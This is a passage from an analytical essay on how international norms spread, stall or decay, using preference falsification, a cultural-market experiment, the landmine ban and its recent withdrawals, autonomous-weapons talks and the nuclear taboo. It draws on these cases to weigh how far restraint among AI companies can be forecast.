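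Kuran applied the argument to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991). He argued that by hiding their antipathy to communism, East Europeans misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising, and made governments they despised look invincible. Once enough people lost their fear, each new protester gave others a reason to join. The theory explains why the cascade happened and implies that nobody could have confidently predicted it. Kuran generalized this conclusion in the title of a later article, *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995).

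Even anonymous surveys of what people want are not enough to predict a cascade, because people act on what they expect of others. Communist governments did run opinion polls, though in Czechoslovakia the official bulletin of results carried a reminder to researchers not to show it even to friends. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp used surveys from 1990 to argue that East German protesters had overestimated their chances of changing the regime. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann considered the survey data inadequate. Asking people in 1990 what they had expected in 1989 is risky because they already knew the outcome.

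Publishing a survey can also change the outcome it was meant to predict, as the poll did in the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues. A public survey of AI executives could forecast a slowdown well partly because the survey helped cause the slowdown.

Kuran's model describes people who conceal a wish for change, but preference falsification can also involve pretending to want it. An executive who wants to slow down may talk about winning because investors expect it, which makes a restraint norm look weaker than it is. Another may plan to race but praise restraint because the public expects it, which makes the norm look stronger. A forecaster therefore doesn't know in which direction to correct for the error.

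### Chance

Even if we knew exactly what people privately want, we still couldn't predict some outcomes. Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), using a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most of them from a site for teenagers. Participants chose songs to hear, rated them, and could download them. Some saw only the band and song names, while the others could also see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

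The experimenters divided this second group at random into eight "worlds". Every song started with no downloads in each world, and participants saw only the counts from their own. This repeated the same process eight times, with the same songs and similar audiences. The experimenters used a song's share of downloads in the group that saw no counts to measure its quality, because that share reflected how much people liked the song when they could not follow one another.

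In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than in the group without counts. To measure unpredictability, Salganik and colleagues averaged the difference in each song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds. These differences were larger than those between random halves of the group without counts. They were larger still in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

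The experiment also helps explain why cascades look inevitable afterwards. The more people know about one another's choices, the more they agree, so the winner in any one world seems to have been the obvious favourite. Only someone who could see the other seven worlds would know that a different song might have won. Researchers studying international norms have only one world to observe, so they cannot make that comparison.

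False information can set off the same process. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, inverted the popularity rankings so that the least popular songs appeared most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the effect did not hold for the market as a whole.

A listener risks almost nothing by choosing a song, and doesn't fall behind a rival by picking an unpopular one. Governments and companies also bargain, make threats and sign agreements, which could make their behaviour either more or less predictable than that of listeners. But there is still a limit on what a forecaster can learn by studying the merits of a norm. For the best and worst songs, merit ruled out some outcomes, but the rest depended on the order in which people happened to arrive. There are only a handful of leading AI companies, so one early decision could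 matter a great deal, and accidents won't average out.

### Norms that people dispute or abandon

In Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle, a norm moves in one direction, though it can stop before the end. Later scholars have objected that norms also change in meaning, meet organised resistance, and disappear.

Antje Wiener, in *A Theory of Contestation* (2014), argues that a norm has no fixed meaning for states to accept or reject. People work out what it requires as they apply it, and those with different backgrounds reach different answers even when they endorse the same words. She argues that people have more reason to respect a norm if they have had the chance to contest it, so she does not see these disputes as a sign of failure. But they make a norm's adopters hard to count. Amodei and the AI Futures Project both favour "pacing" and define it differently, so it is unclear whether they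 support the same norm.

Resistance can also come from people as skilled as the norm's promoters. Alan Bloomfield's *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* (2016) coined the word "antipreneur" for an actor who defends an established norm against a new one. Antipreneurs have an advantage because the existing arrangement continues unless somebody changes it. In a body that decides by consensus, one determined state may be able to block a new rule. Competition is the established practice in AI, so opponents of restraint can often succeed by delaying the agreement its supporters need.

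Norms can also disappear after they have spread. Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn, in *Why international norms disappear sometimes* (2012), argue that a norm is in danger when some states violate it and nobody punishes them, because others then follow. A competing norm may replace it, and if there is none, the old norm lapses. How quickly this happens depends partly on how precise the norm is and how stable its surroundings are. The risk is not only theoretical, since states have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty and the banking industry's climate alliance has collapsed.

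The life cycle can explain some of this. Finnemore and Sikkink expected successful norms to become the standards that newer ones compete against, so one norm replacing another is part of the same cycle. Threshold models go further, because they allow for a group abandoning restraint after adopting it. Finnemore later wrote that shared beliefs are rarely settled for all time, and gave the example of conquest. States once accepted that the victor kept the spoils but came to reject this over the twentieth century, and she thought that events in Crimea had put even that change in doubt. A useful prediction about AI would therefore have to cover whether restraint lasts as well as whether it spreads.

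### Explanations that fit any outcome

A more damaging complaint is that the theory can explain whatever happens. Kuran made this point about revolutions, arguing that once a society's hidden conflicts are exposed, a writer with a little imagination can use them to support almost any social theory.

Some ideas in norm research can explain either success or failure after the fact. Finnemore and Sikkink used the hypothesis about harm to innocent people to explain why temperance failed, and suggested that it might also explain why norms against drinking grew stronger once the effects on unborn children became widely known. But temperance campaigners had always stressed the violence and poverty that drunken husbands inflicted on their families, so the same hypothesis would have explained the campaign's success. The term "critical state" can also fit either outcome. If an important country stays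 out and the norm fails, one can conclude that the country was critical, and if the norm spreads anyway, as the landmine ban did without the United States, that not every critical state had to join.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that where a treaty exists, its entry into force could stand in for the tipping point, since the text specifies how many countries must ratify. That number is public in advance, but negotiators choose it for legal and political reasons, and it may be far from the level at which adoption sustains itself.

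A defender of the theory can reply that it was never meant to give dates. Kuran compared his subject to medical research on why apparently healthy people die suddenly of heart attacks. A doctor can't say when a patient will have one but can say who is at higher risk, and is sometimes right to act on it. Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*, on the Arab uprisings of 2011, similarly argues that unforeseen uprisings are possible wherever repression stops people from expressing their political preferences openly, which indicates where they could happen but not when. The French sociologist François Chazel was more doubtful. He gave some credit to the arguments that revolutions are unpredictable, because too much uncertainty remains, above all about whether people will mobilise.

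The reply is reasonable, but no outcome could count against the claim that restraint is possible, and the same claim is true of almost any norm. A conditional forecast needs a probability, and someone has to check many such probabilities against what happened.

### A fair test

The test would begin by defining norms strictly enough to exclude vague aspirations. Finnemore distinguishes norms from principles, which often don't specify who must do what. "AI should be safe" is a principle. "Companies do not release a frontier model before outside testing" specifies the actors and the behaviour, and it becomes a norm if the relevant companies come to share that expectation.

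Researchers would then list candidate norms before knowing which ones succeed, including causes that no large organisation had taken up. They would score each norm on conditions such as clarity, the support of critical actors and fit with existing norms. Scorers of past cases should not know the outcome, though this is hard to arrange for well-known cases. The researchers would also set a deadline, the level of adoption that counts as success, and how long that level must last.

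The forecasts would have to beat a simple guess. If 12 of 60 norms succeed, someone who always predicts failure is right 80% of the time without being able to tell which norms will succeed. A better measure than the share of correct forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and giving every norm a 20% chance scores 0.16. If backing by prominent states were as informative as in the second row of the earlier table, forecasts of 56% with backing and 5% without it would score about 0.11. Those probabilities would have to come from an earlier set of cases, since any theory does well on the cases used to build it.

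The closest attempts come from experiments and the study of revolutions. Andreoni and colleagues met most of the standard by counting the failures and testing their model on held-out groups, but only for students whose payoffs they controlled. Foran (1997) explored using a theory of the origins of Third World revolutions, built from past cases, for prediction in a globalising world. This at least puts the conditions on record before the outcome. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) turned Kuran's theory into a computer simulation to identify which conditions make cascades more or less likely. A simulation can be run thousands of times, while history happens only once, but its results hold for the real world only if it models people's behaviour accurately.

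The AI race is a single case, and a single outcome can't show whether a forecast of 30% was better than one of 60%. More specific forecasts would help, such as whether a named company will delay a finished model by a given date, or whether a second company will follow within six months. Forecasters could score dozens of these well before anyone knew how the race ended. But the outcomes would not be independent, since one shock could change all of them at once, so thirty correct forecasts about the same few companies would be much weaker evidence than thirty about unrelated norms.

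## Landmines and autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign against landmines in 1992 and the campaign against autonomous weapons twenty years later. Both campaigns worked with the Red Cross and a group of sympathetic smaller states, and both first sought new rules under the same UN convention in Geneva. The landmine campaign had a treaty within about five years, whereas by December 2026 the autonomous weapons campaign had only an agreement to continue talks until 2028. The campaigns used similar enough methods that their different results are a fair, if small, test of the conditions for success that Finnemore and Sikkink collected.

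### The road to Ottawa

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or comes close, sometimes decades after the war has ended. In October 1997 the Norwegian Nobel Committee estimated that probably more than 100 million of them were scattered across several continents, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Campaigners publicised photographs of farmers and children who had lost legs. In January 1997 Diana, Princess of Wales, met amputees in Angola and walked through a minefield in front of the world's press. Finnemore and Sikkink expected norms to address this kind of harm most successfully, because the causal chain from act to injury is so short.

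The first landmine talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. New rules under the CCW require every party's agreement. The states that used mines most would not accept a ban, and by 1996 the talks had produced only modest limits. In October of that year, Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, hosted a conference of 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa. At the close, he invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty.

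In the process that began with Axworthy's invitation, a state that objected could only stay out, whereas under the CCW it could stop the rule for everybody. The United States came to the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997 asking for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when the other governments refused. The treaty they adopted commits each party "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. It allows no reservations, and it gives parties four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their mined land.

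Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point in May 1997, when 60 states, about a third of the total, supported a landmine ban. They suggest that Britain and France, which both produced mines, may have contributed to the cascade by backing the ban in the middle of that year. Both countries had just elected new governments, so their shift may have had causes other than peer pressure.

*Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (Petrova 2019) offers better evidence on why the smaller states moved. Petrova studied the landmine treaty and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, and concluded that both cascades began earlier than the life cycle predicts and for different reasons. Governments wanted to be leaders, and campaigners praised them for it. They were not yet copying their peers or trying to escape public shame. Petrova also argues that a norm can take off because great powers oppose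 it. A plausible reason is that a country such as Canada or Norway could lead on landmines only while Washington was not.

### Signing and ratifying

Representatives of 122 countries signed the landmine treaty in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997, and Canada was unusual in ratifying it on the day it signed. Finnemore and Sikkink mistakenly write that 124 states "ratified" the treaty that month. A government that signs declares that it intends to join, but it is not legally bound until it ratifies. The treaty needed 40 ratifications to enter into force and did so on 1 March 1999, so 124 states cannot have ratified it in December 1997.

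The slip matters because it obscures what states had done at each stage. By May 1997, 60 states had said that they supported a ban, and by December, 122 had promised to join one. Axworthy had also set the date of the signing ceremony more than a year ahead. Governments that might have joined over several years all signed in the same two days, so the jump from 60 to 122 exaggerates how suddenly they changed their minds. The hypothesis that norms tip at around a third of states rests largely on women's suffrage and this case, where the count mixes statements of support with promises to join.

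The norm still spread quickly by stricter measures. Global Rift notes that Canada's Library of Parliament calls the treaty's entry into force the fastest of any multilateral arms treaty. Parties have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Armies had paid for those mines and could have used them, so destroying them meets the test of a costly change in behaviour much more clearly than signing the treaty does.

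### The states that stayed out

The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban treaty. Global Rift credits the treaty with making landmines shameful even for them, and says that the major holdouts largely avoided using mines for years. The claim about use is truer of some holdouts than of others.

The United States last used anti-personnel mines in quantity in the Gulf War of 1991. It stopped exporting them in 1992 and stopped making them in 1997. The first two changes came before the treaty, so it can't have caused them, although pressure from campaigners may have helped end exports. American restraint has since weakened. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group in Washington, reports that the United States supplied mines to Ukraine despite its export ban and a 2022 policy against such transfers. Supporters of the transfer argued that these mines are safer because they self-destruct.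 By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, the fact that supporters felt bound to justify the transfer is evidence that the norm still had influence. In 2025 the United States lifted its ban on using anti-personnel mines.

Russia gives the norm much less support. Its forces laid mines in Chechnya soon after the treaty entered into force, and Ukraine's foreign ministry says they have used them extensively in Ukraine since 2014. China has kept the option of using mines but has not visibly used them. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual report, lists China and Russia among 12 non-parties that develop, produce or acquire anti-personnel mines. According to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), the 2026 edition found new use by the governments of Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, but not by China or the United States.

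The norm seems to have made using mines more politically damaging for these three governments, but not unthinkable. Moderate political damage was enough to deter use where the military need was small, as it was for the United States after 1991. Russia has fought two large land wars since 1999 and used mines in both despite the political damage.

### Five withdrawals

No country left the Mine Ban Treaty in its first quarter-century. Then Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five governments cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, or what ABC News quotes as the "security situation in our region".

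Finland has said the most about what it will do now that it is free to use landmines. It plans to acquire one million, roughly the number it destroyed after joining the treaty in 2012. *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026) objects to the purchase on behalf of the charity Action on Armed Violence. The Finnish army expects to be fully able to use mines again by the end of 2027 (Nordic Defence Sector, *FOI says that Finland's mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces*, 2026).

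Ukraine could not leave in the same way. A withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but a party at war when the six months end stays bound until the war is over. Ukraine instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty. Canada, the UN and legal experts replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. Landmine Monitor found that Ukraine had been using mines.

Panke and Petersohn's theory of norm decay implies that more states should follow when violations go unpunished. By late November 2026 that had not happened. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the mine-clearance charity MAG, mentions no exits beyond the five and reports that Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga had recently joined. The treaty had 166 parties on 1 December 2025, and 162 after the five departures and Lebanon's arrival. The five were only 3% of its members, but they included most of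 those sharing a land border with Russia, for whom the ban had become most burdensome.

The simple formula for the gain from restraint, bx − c, describes their position well. The invasion of Ukraine raised c, the disadvantage of going without mines. A large x, the share of states already restrained, did not offset this, because Russia, the neighbour whose restraint mattered to Finland and Poland, had never adopted the norm. If each state is weighted by the threat it poses to Finland, x was close to zero all along, and Finland had complied because c was low.

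### Whether the norm had been internalised

Judging whether a norm was internalised requires evidence from before the exits, or from how officials reasoned. If giving way under threat were enough to show that a norm was never internalised, the idea would be untestable, since one could say the same after any collapse.

*Från umbärlig till nödvändig* ("From dispensable to necessary"), a study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), offers some evidence of how Finland reasoned. It examines what made the ban possible for Finland and what brought the mines back. The factors it lists include political changes in Finland and the United States, the state of Finland's population and economy, and, above all, new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics after the experience of Ukraine. A government considers such factors when it weighs a weapon's usefulness. If Finnish officials had internalised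 the ban, they would have been slower to ask how useful mines were, just as few governments now consider whether taking the vote from women would be useful.

The dates of joining support the same conclusion. Finland joined fifteen years after the Ottawa ceremony. Poland signed in 1997 but did not ratify until 2012, and the Baltic states joined between 2003 and 2005, at about the time they entered NATO and the European Union. None of these five states was among those that rushed to lead in 1997, but Norway was. It hosted the final negotiations and ratified in 1998, and it has not left the treaty, although it also has a land border with Russia.

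Sweden has also stayed in the treaty, despite some military disadvantage. It reads the treaty so strictly that its forces can't plan or operate alongside Finnish mines, according to Nordic Defence Sector, even though the two countries are now allies and expect to defend the same territory. A government that complies to its own disadvantage is more likely to have internalised the norm than one that has never had a reason to break it. Most of the 162 parties are hard to judge by that standard, because a country with no hostile neighbour and no plans to fight a land war would behave the same whether or not it had internalised the norm.

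Norway and Finland are only one pair of countries, and they differ in other ways. Norway's border with Russia is much shorter, and Norway has an unusual reputation as a peacemaker to protect. Most likely, some countries were more deeply committed to the norm than others, and nobody could easily tell which until 2022. Kuran made a similar argument about citizens who obey a government they privately dislike.

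### Votes against killer robots

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began its public work in 2013, after the slow start that Carpenter described, and parties to the CCW began discussing these weapons in Geneva in 2014. In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the Red Cross jointly called for new international law. Guterres wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, 2023).

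The UN General Assembly, which decides by vote rather than consensus, passed its first resolution on the subject that year. Each resolution goes first to the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, and then to the full Assembly.

| Year | For, in committee | Against | Abstained | For, in the full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | 152 |
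| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | 166 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | 164 |

Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the resolution in committee in 2023, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) report the later committee votes. In the full Assembly in December 2025, six states voted against and seven abstained, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Stop Killer Robots counted 163 states in favour in October 2026.

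Support was at about 85% of UN members in the first vote and stayed there, which does not look like the beginning or middle of a cascade. The small changes mean little because the totals move with attendance. The forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* explains that the rise from 161 to 166 in late 2024 came from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada, which all recorded a yes in the full Assembly.

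At least one-third of states supported resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, but the norm did not tip. The resolutions only expressed concern, asked the Secretary-General to collect views, and arranged more talks, so even a government that planned to build autonomous weapons could vote for them. The 60 states that supported a landmine ban in May 1997 are better compared with the states that want binding rules on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots found 98 states that supported negotiating a binding agreement or were open to it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). That is about half of UN members, well above the share at which Finnemore and Sikkink thought the landmine norm had tipped, but it has not led to a treaty.

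### One objection is enough

The talks that could produce binding rules have taken place under the CCW, which decides by consensus. In 2023 its parties told a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a draft. In September 2025, 42 states said the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 said so, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

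The decision fell to the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, and an overwhelming majority of states wanted such a mandate. The talks failed on 21 November after an all-night session. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the *Guardian*'s account, adds that the CCW has made no new law on weapons in thirty years.

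The conference gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an agreement by consensus, rather than a mandate to negotiate one. Governments will decide whether it should be binding only when the draft is complete. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Guterres's deadline of 2026 will pass without a treaty or a firm commitment to negotiate one.

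Accounts differ on who was responsible for stopping the mandate. The *Guardian* emphasised Russia, while *Jurist* named both Russia and the United States. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Either country could have stopped the mandate alone under the consensus rule, so it makes little sense to ask which was decisive.

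The consensus rule also conceals how much opposition there is. A government with doubts about a treaty can avoid criticism by staying silent while Russia objects, so other governments can't tell whether it would sign. In the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, groups changed much more often when a poll showed members what the others wanted. A consensus forum tends to hide that information. The Ottawa process worked more like a poll, because each government had to decide in public whether to attend.

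Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could leave the CCW too. The landmine campaign did so within months of a disappointing review conference, and the campaign to ban cluster munitions later took a similar course. The General Assembly could also open negotiations by majority vote. Yet after more than ten years of talks in Geneva, the seven states still brought their proposal to the CCW, where one objection could defeat it. They presumably believe that a treaty would achieve too little without the main developers, and so regard Russia and the United States as critical states.

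### Why one campaign tipped and the other stalled

The most familiar explanation for the stall is that autonomous weapons lacked a clear definition. A landmine is easy to identify and the objection to it is easy to state, but autonomy comes in degrees. Armies have long used missile defences that pick their own targets once an operator switches them on, and governments could argue for years about where human supervision ends. On 5 September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The Review Conference still failed eleven weeks later. That is a short time, but if the lack of a definition had been the main obstacle, agreeing on one should have changed some government's position. It is more likely that the dispute over wording had given opponents a respectable way to delay.

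The lack of visible victims also hurt the campaign. When it began, there were none to photograph, and a disarmament campaigner could dismiss the problem as science fiction. ABC News reports that even in November 2026 activists spoke of armed drones striking on their own in only a few conflict zones. But campaigners have won a ban without victims before. In 1995 the parties to the CCW prohibited, by consensus, lasers designed to blind people before any army had deployed them. So neither the consensus rule nor the absence of victims can be enough on its own to stop a norm.

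Great-power opposition doesn't by itself distinguish the cases either, because the United States, Russia and China also stayed out of the landmine treaty. But their absence would undermine a ban on autonomous weapons more than it undermined the ban on landmines. Much of the harm from landmines in the 1990s occurred in countries such as Angola and Cambodia, where local governments and rebels had laid mines made in many different countries. A treaty could prevent much of that harm by reducing supply and funding clearance, even if the great powers refused to sign. Autonomous weapons depend on advanced technology, and the leading developers are among the states that want to avoid restrictions. A ban without those states would mainly restrain countries that have no such weapons.

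The remaining explanation is expected military value. Blinding lasers offered armies little that they could not do by other means, and most governments thought the same of mines in 1997. Autonomous weapons promise faster decisions, fewer soldiers at risk and drones that keep working when the enemy jams their signals, and no major power is sure that it would be safe if a rival had them first. Military value is also the only one of these explanations that fits the withdrawals from the landmine treaty. Between 1997 and 2025, the definition of a mine did not change, the great powers stayed outside the treaty, and victims remained as visible as ever, with ABC News reporting 6,929 casualties in 2025, about 84% of them civilians. But Finland and its neighbours came to think that mines would be more useful against a Russian army.

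Finnemore and Sikkink's list covers whether a norm is clear, whom it protects and who promotes it, but does not directly include how much its adopters must give up. Threshold models do include this, as the cost c, and judging by these weapons, it may matter more than anything on the list. An analyst risks inferring c from the outcome, by calling a weapon valuable because states refused to ban it. A forecaster would have to measure c beforehand, perhaps from procurement budgets or military doctrine. The Finnish case suggests that the forecaster would also need to repeat the measurement, because a single war can change c.

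Timing makes the problem harder for campaigners against new weapons. Photographs of victims would strengthen their case, but these will become common only once armies use autonomous weapons widely, and by then they will have built their plans around these weapons. Landmine campaigners, by contrast, had decades of injuries to show, and most generals thought they could do without landmines.

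## Nuclear weapons

Military value seems to have determined whether the norms on landmines and autonomous weapons took hold, and few weapons matter more to their owners than nuclear ones. Yet no state has exploded one in war since August 1945. This record, often cited as proof that bitter rivals can restrain themselves, concerns only one of four norms about nuclear weapons, and the four have fared very differently.

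| Norm | What it requires | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Against use | No state explodes a nuclear weapon in war | No use since 1945 |
| Against spread | States without nuclear weapons do not acquire them | Nine states have them |
| Against testing | No state carries out a nuclear test explosion | Only North Korea has openly tested since 1998 |
| Against possession | States with nuclear weapons give them up | Only South Africa has given up weapons it built itself |

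### Why nobody has used one

The usual explanation for non-use is deterrence, the fear that the victim or its allies would strike back. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, called this explanation "either wrong or incomplete". The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after Hiroshima, and for several more it had little to fear from Soviet retaliation against its own cities, yet it did not use them in Korea. It also did not use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam or Iraq, which had none. Nuclear weapons did not always deter states without them, either. China attacked American troops in Korea in 1950, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982.

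Tannenwald argues that leaders also held back because they came to see nuclear use as wrong, or expected others to see it that way. She uses "taboo" to mean this belief, not the record of non-use, which could have other causes. Her later book, also called *The Nuclear Taboo*, traces the belief through four wars in which American leaders considered nuclear weapons: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. In 1945 few officials thought the bomb needed a separate moral rule. By 1953 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was telling the National Security Council that he wanted to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. His complaint is good evidence for the norm because he had no reason to invent it.

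Most promoters of the nuclear taboo were outside the government it restrained. Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* credits a worldwide grassroots movement, the power politics of the Cold War, and the efforts of non-nuclear states. Some promoters were cynical. The Soviet Union had far fewer bombs than the United States around 1950, so it had an obvious interest in making them shameful.

American leaders also had practical reasons for restraint. Korea and Vietnam had few targets suited to nuclear weapons. In 1991 Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had his staff study a nuclear attack on Iraqi troops. They found that destroying a single division would take a considerable number of weapons, which confirmed his doubts that nuclear weapons were practical. Tannenwald also acknowledges that rationalists can explain the taboo itself, as a convention that suits everyone because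 the weapons are so destructive and nobody can defend against them. The documents show that officials felt the taboo, but not how they would have acted if a nuclear strike had promised to win a war easily.

### What the surveys found

Opinion researchers can ask that question directly. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) argues that if something is truly taboo, changing its costs and benefits should not easily change people's belief that it is wrong.

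*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) gave Americans a mock news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a laboratory in Syria. The president could order a nuclear or a conventional strike, and both would kill about the same number of civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of destroying the laboratory, while the conventional strike's chance varied from 90% to 45%. When the two were equally effective, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike was half as likely to work, about half did. Opponents of nuclear use mostly worried about setting a precedent that would endanger the United States or its allies, which is a practical objection more than a moral one.

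Sagan and Valentino gave respondents a harsher choice in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). They designed the scenario to resemble President Truman's dilemma in 1945, as *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) explains. Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier, the United States invades, and the war stalls. The president can march on Tehran, which would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by bombing Mashhad, its second-largest city. Different groups of respondents read about different kinds of bombing.

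| Alternative to the march on Tehran | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|
| Nuclear strike killing 100,000 civilians | 55.6% |
| Nuclear strike killing 2 million civilians | 47.7% |
| Conventional bombing killing 100,000 civilians | 67.3% |

Support for a nuclear strike showed no statistically significant change when the strike killed twenty times as many people. The better measure of a nuclear taboo is the difference in support between the nuclear and conventional attacks that each kill 100,000 people. That difference was 11.7 percentage points, which suggests that some people, but not many, object to nuclear weapons as such. In another version, about 40% preferred the nuclear strike even when the United States could end the war with a compromise peace.

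Tannenwald's main reply is that these surveys do not reproduce a real decision. Respondents answer alone, within minutes, about a story whose consequences they know in advance. A president would face objections from advisers, allies and political opponents, and the taboo works largely through what those people expect of the president. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) also objected that the scenarios are fictitious and lack real political stakes. They built their own experiment around what Donald Trump had said about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election.

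Newer surveys have done little to restore confidence in the public's aversion to nuclear use. American planners long assumed that nuclear use would appal people abroad more than at home, an argument Schwartz (2024) traces to a 1950 policy document. He tested it with surveys in the United States and India that varied which country carried out a hypothetical attack. According to his account in Lawfare, support ranged from 37% to 54% and was no lower when the attacker was an ally or partner than when it was the respondents' own country. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents had no nuclear retaliation to fear. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* reports experiments, begun in 2019, that reuse the Iran scenario. Answers depended heavily on context and on the individual, and showed no general human attitude to nuclear use.

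The surveys weaken Tannenwald's claim that leaders hold back because the public would condemn them, but they do little to weaken her evidence about what leaders believed. If leaders expect outrage that would not come, the norm rests partly on a mistake about public opinion and could be as fragile as the regimes Kuran studied. The development of smaller and more accurate nuclear weapons offers one test of whether restraint comes from a taboo or a calculation. A moral prohibition should survive that development, while an aversion based on civilian deaths or poor military results should weaken. The question has practical importance because the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports a shift in American planning toward limited nuclear war.

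### Racing without using

The United States and the Soviet Union rapidly built nuclear weapons in the same decades that they refrained from using them. The table gives approximate numbers of warheads, excluding retired ones awaiting dismantlement. The American figures come from official records, and the Soviet and Russian figures are outside estimates.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
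|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 300 | 5 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1970 | 26,000 | 11,700 |
| 1986 | 23,300 | 40,000 |
| 2025 | 3,700 | 4,300 |

The American stockpile grew about sixtyfold in the 1950s, the decade in which Dulles complained about the taboo. Deterrence theory made the buildup seem consistent with the taboo, because each side could present more weapons as a way to prevent their use. So a norm about how a technology is used can hold for decades without slowing the race to build it. Most of the norms that campaigners want for AI are about building it.

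Agreements to limit the nuclear arms race usually followed a scare or a change in political relations. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union installed a hotline, and in 1963 they agreed with Britain to stop testing above ground. In 1972 they capped their long-range missile launchers but not the warheads on each missile, and both then fitted missiles with several warheads. The total number of weapons fell only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and sought better relations with the West. A 1987 treaty eliminated about 2,700 missiles, with each side inspecting the other's compliance, and a 1991 treaty cut long-range weapons.

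One large exception to the use of verified treaties came in the autumn of 1991, when Presidents Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons through parallel announcements, without a treaty or inspections. The Soviet Union was falling apart, and both men feared that control of its weapons would be lost. These circumstances may have made up for the lack of verification.

Two states owned nearly all the warheads, and they bargained with each other. That bargaining mattered much more than how many other governments favoured restraint, so none of this was a norm cascade.

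### The end of New START

The last of these treaties, New START, took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the two countries made eighteen inspection visits a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. According to Breaking Defense (2026), Vladimir Putin refused inspections in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the caps, and the Biden administration made the same promise. The limits outlasted the inspections by about three years, though each side could still watch the other by satellite.

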